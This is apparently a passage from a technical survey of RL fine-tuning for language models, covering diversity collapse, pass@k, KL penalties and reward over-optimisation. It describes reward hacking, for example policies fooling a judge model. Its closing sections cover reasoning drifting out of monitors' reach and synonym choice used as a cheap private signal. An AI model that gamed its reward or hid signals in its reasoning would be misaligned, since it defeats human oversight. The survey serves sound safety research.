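Their alternative, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), gives each response in a group a target share proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$ and adds the squared difference between that share and the policy's share to the GRPO loss. Because the probability of a text falls with its length, DMPO computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token. A perfect match therefore does not guarantee that the policy's probabilities are proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, although Li and colleagues say it does. For example, two responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens, each with an average log-probability of −0.2, have equal shares, but their probabilities are $e^{-20}$ and $e^{-200}$.

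On a set of hard optimisation puzzles, DMPO's solutions scored 43.9% for closeness to the best solution, compared with 40.1% for GRPO's. On puzzles presented as images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%, respectively. These scores measure solution quality, which a better search could improve without making the trained model more diverse.

### Kinds of diversity

"Diversity" can refer to at least five properties of a model's output: the entropy of its next-token choices, the variety of its wording, the variety of its meanings, the number of different final answers, and the number of different ways it solves a problem. These properties can move in opposite directions. For example, a model that rephrases one idea in many ways has high token entropy and varied wording but little variety of meaning.

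GX-Chen and colleagues measured several of these on open-ended questions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model, then sampled ten responses to each test prompt and scored them with a different reward model. RLOO in the table is a policy-gradient method that uses the average reward of the other responses as its baseline. They added MARA to a method of this type. The wording score counts distinct sequences of one to five words. The semantic score is the average distance between numerical representations of the responses' meaning. The last column estimates how many of the ten responses differ in content.

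| Method | Test reward | Wording diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Under GRPO and RLOO, wording diversity rose by about a fifth or more while semantic diversity fell by about an eighth. Someone who measured only wording would conclude that training had made the model more varied. MARA raised test reward and wording diversity further but did not recover the lost semantic diversity. The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version of MARA differs noticeably from the others there, though not decisively.

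Their drug design experiment shows a similar split. In one of two tasks, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules within a fixed budget, compared with 6,569 for the standard algorithm, but it scored lower on a measure of broad structural variety (59 against 67).

When only one answer is right, the number of different final answers is also a poor measure of useful variety by itself. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, and the average number of different answers to a problem fell from 18.2 to between 4.0 and 4.4. With only one right answer per problem, nearly all of the lost answers were wrong.

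d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this by using problems with many correct solutions and a program that identifies which solution a response contains. They measure the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions,

$$D=1-\sum_c q_c^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that use solution $c$. An even split between two solutions gives 0.5, and a single solution gives 0.

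This measure is useful because simple counts of different correct solutions also rise with accuracy. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and divides its correct responses evenly between two solutions. Eight samples contain 1.14 different correct solutions on average. If training raises accuracy to 80% and shifts the split to 95:5, the average rises to 1.28, although $D$ falls from 0.5 to 0.095.

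### Measurements on problems with many solutions

Preference-trained models were known to lose diversity before reasoning models became common. The standard reference is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) by Kirk and colleagues. GX-Chen and colleagues adopted its measure of diversity in wording.

D'Aliberti and colleagues extend the question to checkable tasks with their benchmark, ModeBench. Its five domains are graph colouring, an arithmetic puzzle, Python programs, algebra, and meal planning under constraints. Different solutions are different routes to the same result in the arithmetic and algebra tasks, but different valid answers in colouring and meal planning.

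They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, a variant that scales updates by the group's success rate. $D$ fell in 14 of 15 combinations of method and domain. On the Python tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, $D$ fell by about 99% on average, compared with 51–65% for the larger models.

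Released frontier models also repeat themselves on these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, attempted each of 128 graphs eight times. All 1,024 colourings were correct, but each graph received only 1.16 different colourings on average. Across seven such models, 99.1% of problems on the three easier levels had a correct answer, and the average $D$ was 0.232. The most varied model with fewer than two billion parameters solved 27.3% of its problems and had a $D$ of 0.570. The developers' training methods differ and are partly secret, so this comparison cannot show whether reinforcement learning causes the repetition.

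More sampling did little to increase diversity. With 512 attempts per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol produced between one and four of the several hundred known solutions to a typical Python task. With reasoning switched off, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the number of different correct solutions in eight attempts from 0.67 to 1.15, while accuracy per attempt fell from 62.1% to 55.9%.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.3 on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which tests the formula for the optimum. With a correct-or-incorrect reward, the optimum has the same $D$ at every positive $\beta$. In training, larger coefficients preserved more diversity. On meal planning, $D$ was about 0.91 before training, 0.93 after training with $\beta=0.3$, and zero after training without a penalty. The penalty's strength therefore mattered mainly for how far training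 strayed from the target, which supports the view that collapse under equal rewards is largely a fault of optimisation.

A strong penalty can greatly reduce accuracy. At $\beta=0.3$, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct response by only $e^{1/0.3}\approx 28$, so if the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy solves it 22% of the time. On the algebra tasks, the model trained at this setting solved 20.7% of problems within eight attempts. A method that replays stored solutions solved 81.6%, though its correct responses were even less varied.

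That method keeps one example of each correct solution the model has found and regularly trains the model on all of them equally. Averaged over the five domains, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had a $D$ of 0.004 after Dr. GRPO alone and 0.372 with replay. Storing only the first solution to each problem still gave 0.218, so much of the benefit comes from continuing to train on any past success, not from balancing several. Training 50% longer or sampling 50% more responses per group left $D$ below 0.02. If sampling noise causes the collapse, increasing the group size from 16 to 24 is evidently not enough to suppress it.

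### Which errors training removes

For problems with one right answer, variety matters because repeated attempts can then find that answer. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, splits a model's single-sample error rate into four parts by what would remove each error. The first is the accuracy gained by lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, and the second is the further gain from a majority vote over 16 samples. The third covers problems where a correct answer appears among the samples but loses the vote, and the fourth covers problems where all 16 samples are wrong.

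Fan measured these before and after 150 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 500 problems from MATH.

| Part of the error rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by a lower temperature | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Removed by a majority vote | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Correct answer sampled but outvoted | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| No correct answer in 16 samples | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Total | 61.2% | 48.6% |

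All of the net gain comes from errors that one could also reduce without knowing the right answer, by concentrating on the model's most common answers. Outvoted answers rose by the equivalent of only about six problems in a single run, so the rise is weaker evidence than the lack of any improvement. On a harder set of competition problems, the share solved within 16 samples fell from 56.7% to 53.7%.

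Fan attributes the pattern to the training objective. If $q(a)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and $a^*$ is the right answer, then

$$q(a^*)=\tfrac12\Big[2q(a^*)-\sum_a q(a)^2\Big]+\tfrac12\sum_a q(a)^2.$$

The bracket is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good probabilistic predictions are. The last term is half the probability that two samples agree, whether or not they are right. If the model gives a wrong answer probability 0.7 and the right one 0.3, the part of the formula containing the Brier score contributes 0.01 and the last term contributes 0.29.

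The identity alone does not show that training harms minority answers, because raising $q(a^*)$ on a single problem always makes the right answer more likely. The harm arises when problems share parameters. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two types of problem, and 70% of them have answer A while 30% have answer B. If it gives A and B in those proportions, it is right 58% of the time with one attempt and 98% of the time within eight. If it always answers A, both figures are 70%. The second policy has the higher expected reward, but the first has the better Brier score.

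Fan's proposed method trains on the Brier score for most of the run and gradually restores the agreement term near the end. In a simulation, it raised the share of problems solved within 16 samples from 86.6% to 97.8%. It has so far been tested only in simulations, not in language-model training.

### Pass@k at large sampling budgets

With a correct-or-incorrect reward and only a KL penalty, the exact optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of success on a prompt by $e^{1/\beta}$. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, should therefore improve for every $k$ on any prompt that the reference model sometimes solves. A trained model that falls behind its base model at large $k$ has not reached this optimum.

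The theorems in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) show how sharing can cause the gap. They treat training as reweighting a set of solution strategies shared by all prompts. Once strategies are specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some prompt. If the loss falls on the hardest prompts, the base model overtakes the trained one in pass@$k$ at some $k$. This is called a crossover. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which training moves the success rate towards 1 on some problems and lowers it on others.

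Reports of crossovers often rest on few problems. *What Broke & Why* reports that training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and calls this result decisive. On a competition set of 30 problems, that drop in pass@64 would amount to one problem.

Yang tested crossovers more strictly, requiring statistical evidence of both a gain at small $k$ and a loss at larger $k$ on the same problems. Of nine public models evaluated with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for the number of tests. The token limit can create or hide a crossover, because base models run out of tokens more often. DeepScaleR-1.5B had no crossover at 8,000 tokens, one without statistical support at 16,000, and one with statistical support at 32,000.

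Yang then evaluated four models at about 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 samples per problem. The table gives the trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at $k=1$ | Lead at $k=128$ | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | No |
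| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | No |

ProRL is the most relevant model for the claim that long training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Its developers argue that prolonged training across varied domains does this, and their recipe includes the KL penalty and reference resets described in the last section. Yang's results support the claim only in part. ProRL solved about 11 problems that its base model had never solved in 128 attempts, but it never solved 33 that the base model had. On programming tasks with a limit of 8,000 tokens, it improved pass@1, with no clear evidence of a loss at larger $k$. The competition problems do not cover the other domains in its training, where the gains may be larger.

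The losses were concentrated on a few problems, while results on hard problems improved on average. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. The crossover disappeared when Yang removed the 33 lost problems (3.1% of the total) from the comparison. On those problems, a single wrong answer accounted for more than half of the responses. On nine problems, Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model, and it reached the right answer only 17.2% of the time, so more had changed in the model than its opening choice of method.

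In controlled runs starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Yang tested the models on 3,000 new problems with up to $k=4{,}096$ samples per problem. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did at 4,096, though only one of the four crossovers met the strict standard. Cutting the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.0001 made little difference, which is unsurprising because both values are so small. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning gained about half as much as the GRPO models at $k=1$, but it stayed ahead of the base model at every $k$ and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 samples. It had learned from reference solutions to 1,405 problems, which gave it information that the GRPO models could only have found by sampling.

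## What the reference policy prevents that entropy does not

A learned reward model is reliable only near its training data. In reward over-optimisation, training keeps raising the score after the true quality of the text has started to fall. In an extreme case, a policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained without a KL penalty wrote the same gibberish after every prompt.

The KL penalty is much larger for gibberish than for fluent text that is equally likely under the policy, while the entropy bonus is the same for both. Suppose the policy writes 200-token responses of both kinds, and a typical response of either kind has a log-probability of −100 under the policy. The reference gives the fluent response −1 per token, or −200 in total, and the gibberish −10 per token, or −2,000. The KL penalty is then 100β for the fluent response and 1,900β for the gibberish, while the entropy bonus is 100α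 for each. At $\beta=0.05$, gibberish needs 90 more units of reward than fluent text to offset its larger penalty. With a large vocabulary, far more of the possible responses are gibberish than fluent text, so most of the available entropy comes from gibberish.

### How far a policy can usefully move

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for human labels. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judge and labelled pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised policies against them. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the judge's score under reinforcement learning followed

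$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The score rises, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, which moves the peak further out.

The KL penalty did less in these experiments than its usual justification implies. At a given divergence, the judge's score was the same for every penalty coefficient. The penalty's only effect on that score was to make it level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. The penalty also raised the policy's score from the small reward model at the same divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, but it suggests that the penalty mainly limits how far the policy moves from the reference.

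How far it should go depends on the amount of preference data, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a divergence budget of $K$ nats and $M$ comparisons, they prove that no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

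where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from the cost of moving a normal distribution: shifting its mean by $m$ takes $m^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, so $K$ nats buy a shift of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This would explain why the judge's score in the experiments of Gao and colleagues at first grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. The second limit applies because the policy can only pick out good responses among those that the comparisons cover, and the best of $n$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

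The useful divergence therefore grows very slowly with data, rising by about 2.3 nats for ten times as many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the gains. They selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, so the result describes what a given budget can achieve without optimisation errors.

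### Replacing the reference with entropy

If the reference mainly limits distance, an entropy bonus and a low learning rate might do the same job more cheaply. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tried this on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. They trained two Pythia models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, using the policy-gradient method RLOO. The two versions of the reward were

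$$r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\rho(y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_\phi(x,y)-\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, $\rho(y)$ is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, and $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens. The second version rewards average surprisal per token and has no reference. GPT-4o mini judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

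With the 1-billion-parameter model and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, at which the KL penalty works well, every entropy coefficient led to over-optimisation. At $10^{-7}$ training was more stable, and the stable runs won 50–55% of comparisons, against 30–35% for the supervised baseline they started from. But a run with an entropy coefficient of zero also won about 50%, so most of the improvement came from the low learning rate.

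The larger model did worse. No entropy run beat the supervised baseline at either $10^{-7}$ or $5\times10^{-8}$, although the KL-penalised version gave strong results at $10^{-6}$ with the same number of steps. Çağatan and Akgün also tightened PPO's clipping limit from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, but the model still over-optimised.

With a well-chosen KL penalty, the policy's divergence from the reference grew very slowly after the early improvement. In the entropy runs, it kept growing almost linearly, and the steps between successive policies grew too. The 1-billion and 2.8-billion-parameter models ended at nearly the same divergence, but only the larger one collapsed, so no single safe limit on divergence applied to both. The KL penalty also needed careful tuning, and one KL-penalised run over-optimised only because its coefficient was badly chosen.

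Entropy rose in the over-optimised runs and stayed steady or declined in the good ones. Çağatan and Akgün take this as a sign that the bonus makes the problem worse, but the correlation alone can't establish that, because a policy that has drifted into nonsense will have high entropy whatever caused the drift. Penalising entropy instead of rewarding it is a better test. The penalty prevented over-optimisation in the smaller model at $10^{-6}$, with competitive results, but in the larger model it either stalled learning or failed to prevent the collapse.

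These are small models from 2023, trained on one task and scored by an automatic judge. The comparison also changes the weight of the penalty as well as the reference, because only the entropy term is divided by length. For a 50-token summary, the same coefficient gives the entropy term a fiftieth of the KL term's weight. The experiments covered a range of coefficients, so weight alone is unlikely to explain the failures. The results also agree with an earlier finding by Ziegler and colleagues that an entropy bonus produced more varied gibberish.

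### SimPO and why it works offline

A method without a reference does work on fixed preference data. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) trains on pairs in which raters preferred $y$ to $y'$ by maximising the average of

$$\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)-\frac{\alpha}{|y'|}\log\pi(y'\mid x)-\gamma\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred response should win. Çağatan and Akgün derive this loss from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in the same way as DPO follows from the KL-penalised objective. The entropy-only optimum gives the reward as $r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)+\alpha\log Z(x)$, and $\log Z$ again cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. They then replace $\alpha$ with $\alpha/|y|$ and add the margin.

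The order of those steps hides a gap. If the coefficient depends on length from the start, $\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log Z$ differs between two responses of different lengths and does not cancel. Maximising the length-normalised objective directly closes most of the gap. With $\lambda$ as the multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, the optimum satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)+1\big)-\lambda .$$

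$\lambda$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference, which equals SimPO's difference plus $\alpha(1/|y|-1/|y'|)$. For responses of 50 and 100 tokens at $\alpha=1$, this extra term is 0.01. Apart from its added margin, SimPO is therefore very nearly the length-normalised maximum-entropy method.

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that two features of offline training can serve the same purpose as the reference policy. First, the dataset is fixed, so the policy never earns reward for strange text it generates. Second, SimPO's margin replaces the term in the DPO loss that compares the reference policy's probabilities for the two responses. When they trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the batch averages of that term stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a constant could approximate them. However, batch averages can hide large differences between individual pairs, and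 SimPO can match DPO even with a margin of zero, so the data probably matter more than the margin.

The protection is also limited. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which suits DPO, SimPO over-optimised at every margin tested, and larger margins made it worse. At $2\times10^{-7}$, SimPO performed well. Methods with a reference also over-optimise, but less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the rise-and-fall curve of Gao and colleagues to the win rates of such offline methods. Correcting for response length did not eliminate the over-optimisation.

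### Rare responses with enormous scores

A KL penalty can fail even at a very small divergence if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the error. They prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference, while their utility stays at the reference's level.

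Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$. A reward is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(t)$ falls more slowly than any exponential. The proof uses a policy that scores above $t$ with probability $c/t$ and otherwise keeps the reference's relative probabilities, both among responses above $t$ and among the rest. Its average reward is higher than the reference's by at least about $c$, and its KL divergence from the reference is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence approaches zero as $t$ increases. The table shows the calculation for $c=10$.

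| Tail $\bar F(t)$ | Threshold $t$ | New share of responses above $t$ | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light) | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

A heavy-tailed reward makes the target distribution's normalising constant $Z(x)$ infinite at every $\beta$, so the KL-penalised objective has no optimum. Utility barely changes because the policy differs from the reference on very few responses.

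The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one. In the first row of the table, the reference policy produces a response above the threshold once in a billion samples. The failure cannot occur with a bounded reward, such as a checker that returns 0 or 1. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for token sequences that would get the highest possible score from one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha. Producing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the reference and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

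Light-tailed errors can still cause over-optimisation if they depend on quality. A further theorem says that utility grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound. Real errors are probably not independent of quality. In one counterexample, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes random errors only on mediocre responses, those with utility between −1 and 1. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores still go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for them brings utility back to the average. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation at all.

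One reply changes the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. Its order-2 version is

$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The divergence is 11.5 and 18.4 nats for the two heavy-tailed rows of the table, so the trick requires a larger divergence as the threshold rises. A fixed bound on the Rényi divergence provably keeps the expected reward finite for a family of heavy tails that fall like $\exp(-t^\theta)$. In experiments that included deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher Rényi orders reduced the inflation of extreme scores compared with KL.

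Other approaches try to keep the reward accurate instead of keeping the policy close to the reference. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without, but that the penalty was unnecessary once the reward model had learned to give unfamiliar text low scores. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise the squared size of the policy gradient, on the theory that exploits lie on sharp peaks of the reward, where small changes in the text change the score a lot. In one run, where a small judge model graded solutions to grade-school problems, the gradient grew sharply just as the policy learned to fool the judge and the policy's true accuracy collapsed. The new penalty prevented this. It also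 beat a KL penalty on summarisation, judged by GPT, and on mathematics with rule-based rewards. Their proof assumes continuous actions, whereas tokens are discrete, and it does not rule out broad, flat regions where the reward is wrong.

### Drift in written reasoning

With verifiable rewards, the score stays accurate however far the policy moves, and many developers now drop the KL term. The reasoning before the final answer can still change, because a checker that scores only the answer doesn't constrain it. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study how far it can drift, defining drift as the forward KL from human text to the policy, $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{human}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averaged over prompts and covering both reasoning and answer.

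Their first theorem is that reinforcement learning on final answers permits unlimited drift. They model a training run as any sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls, with no KL term. The proof mixes the starting policy with one that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible, followed by the most likely correct answer. As the second policy's share grows, reward never falls and drift goes to infinity. Their second theorem is that drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit, because a policy that avoids the text in its training data has a higher loss. Both theorems concern what the objectives allow. A real run updates the policy in small steps using the policy's own samples, and nothing in particular pushes it toward the least human-like text.

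A KL penalty changes the first result. With rewards of 0 and 1, the KL-only optimum never lowers a response's probability by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so its drift exceeds the reference's by at most $1/\beta$ nats. At $\beta=0.001$ this bound is 1,000 nats, which is too loose to be much of a constraint. More usefully, the optimum keeps correct responses in the reference policy's proportions at every $\beta$, so a correct solution in plain English does not become less likely relative to an equally correct one in private shorthand. As earlier sections showed, actual training does not reliably preserve those proportions, and a small penalty only weakly corrects the deviation.

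The third theorem, the most worrying one for safety, is that for any limit on drift, some higher limit permits a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot constrain drift without constraining reward, and will have to accept more drift when training at the frontier.

That conclusion depends heavily on the definition of drift. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a policy that never does is infinitely far from human text by this measure. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a policy writes exactly as they do, just as legibly, except that it gives correct solutions more often. Its drift is 0.14 nats at 99% accuracy and 0.60 at 99.99%, and every further tenfold cut in errors adds about 0.23 nats. A policy that writes human text half the time and gibberish the other half has a drift of at most $\log 2\approx 0.69$ nats, because the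 forward KL penalises missing human text much more than added nonsense. The reverse KL, which training uses, would be very large for that policy.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that on problems people mostly fail, a policy that keeps human reasoning but gives right answers must be attaching those answers to wrong reasoning, so the words no longer mean what they did. But the policy could instead write the rare correct human arguments more often. Their assumptions give every such argument a nonzero probability, although on very hard problems these arguments may be too rare for training to find. The theorem also does not quantify how much a given limit reduces reward.

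Experiments have given conflicting results on whether keeping a model's reasoning in one language lowers its accuracy. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that rewarding a model for reasoning in the prompt's language lost as much as 30% of the accuracy gain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model whose language consistency fell to zero under an accuracy-only reward and recovered, without losing accuracy, once the reward included consistency. Staying in one language is a weaker requirement than staying legible, so neither result settles whether keeping reasoning legible lowers accuracy.

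### Who can still read the reasoning

Sullivan and Koller tested legibility directly on three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each on GSM8K with five random seeds, using supervised fine-tuning on written solutions and, separately, DAPO, which has no KL term. Three small instruction-tuned models then predicted the trained model's answer from the beginning of each solution, without the question. The gap in the table summarises the difference in how often these predictions were right between the two training methods, over cut-off points from 0 to 90% of the text. A negative gap means that the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow.

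| Base model | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, supervised | Legibility gap, best checkpoints | Legibility gap, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma could solve 8% and 3%. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift appears when a task forces a model to discover new behaviour. Three models are weak evidence for this, since Qwen differs from the others in many ways besides its starting accuracy. The supervised models had also learned to imitate human solutions, so they are an unusually legible baseline. The drift was mild. One Llama model called the price of grooming a dog "the cost of the dog", but its arithmetic was still easy to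 follow.

A second test, which matters more for automated monitoring, used readers that were models with the same base and training method but different random seeds. Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning understood each other less well than the supervised ones did. Each training run seems to have developed its own habits, so a model with the same training may be no better at checking another's reasoning.

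A reference penalty helps people who read reasoning to check a model by discouraging the most visible problem, text that no longer looks like language. It protects much less against ordinary words that carry unusual meanings. If the reference assigns two synonyms equal probability, a policy that uses the choice between them as a private signal is penalized only 0.69 nats each time, or 0.0007 of reward at $\beta=0.001$. Fluency is also not evidence of good content, as Ziegler and colleagues' run with the flipped signs showed.
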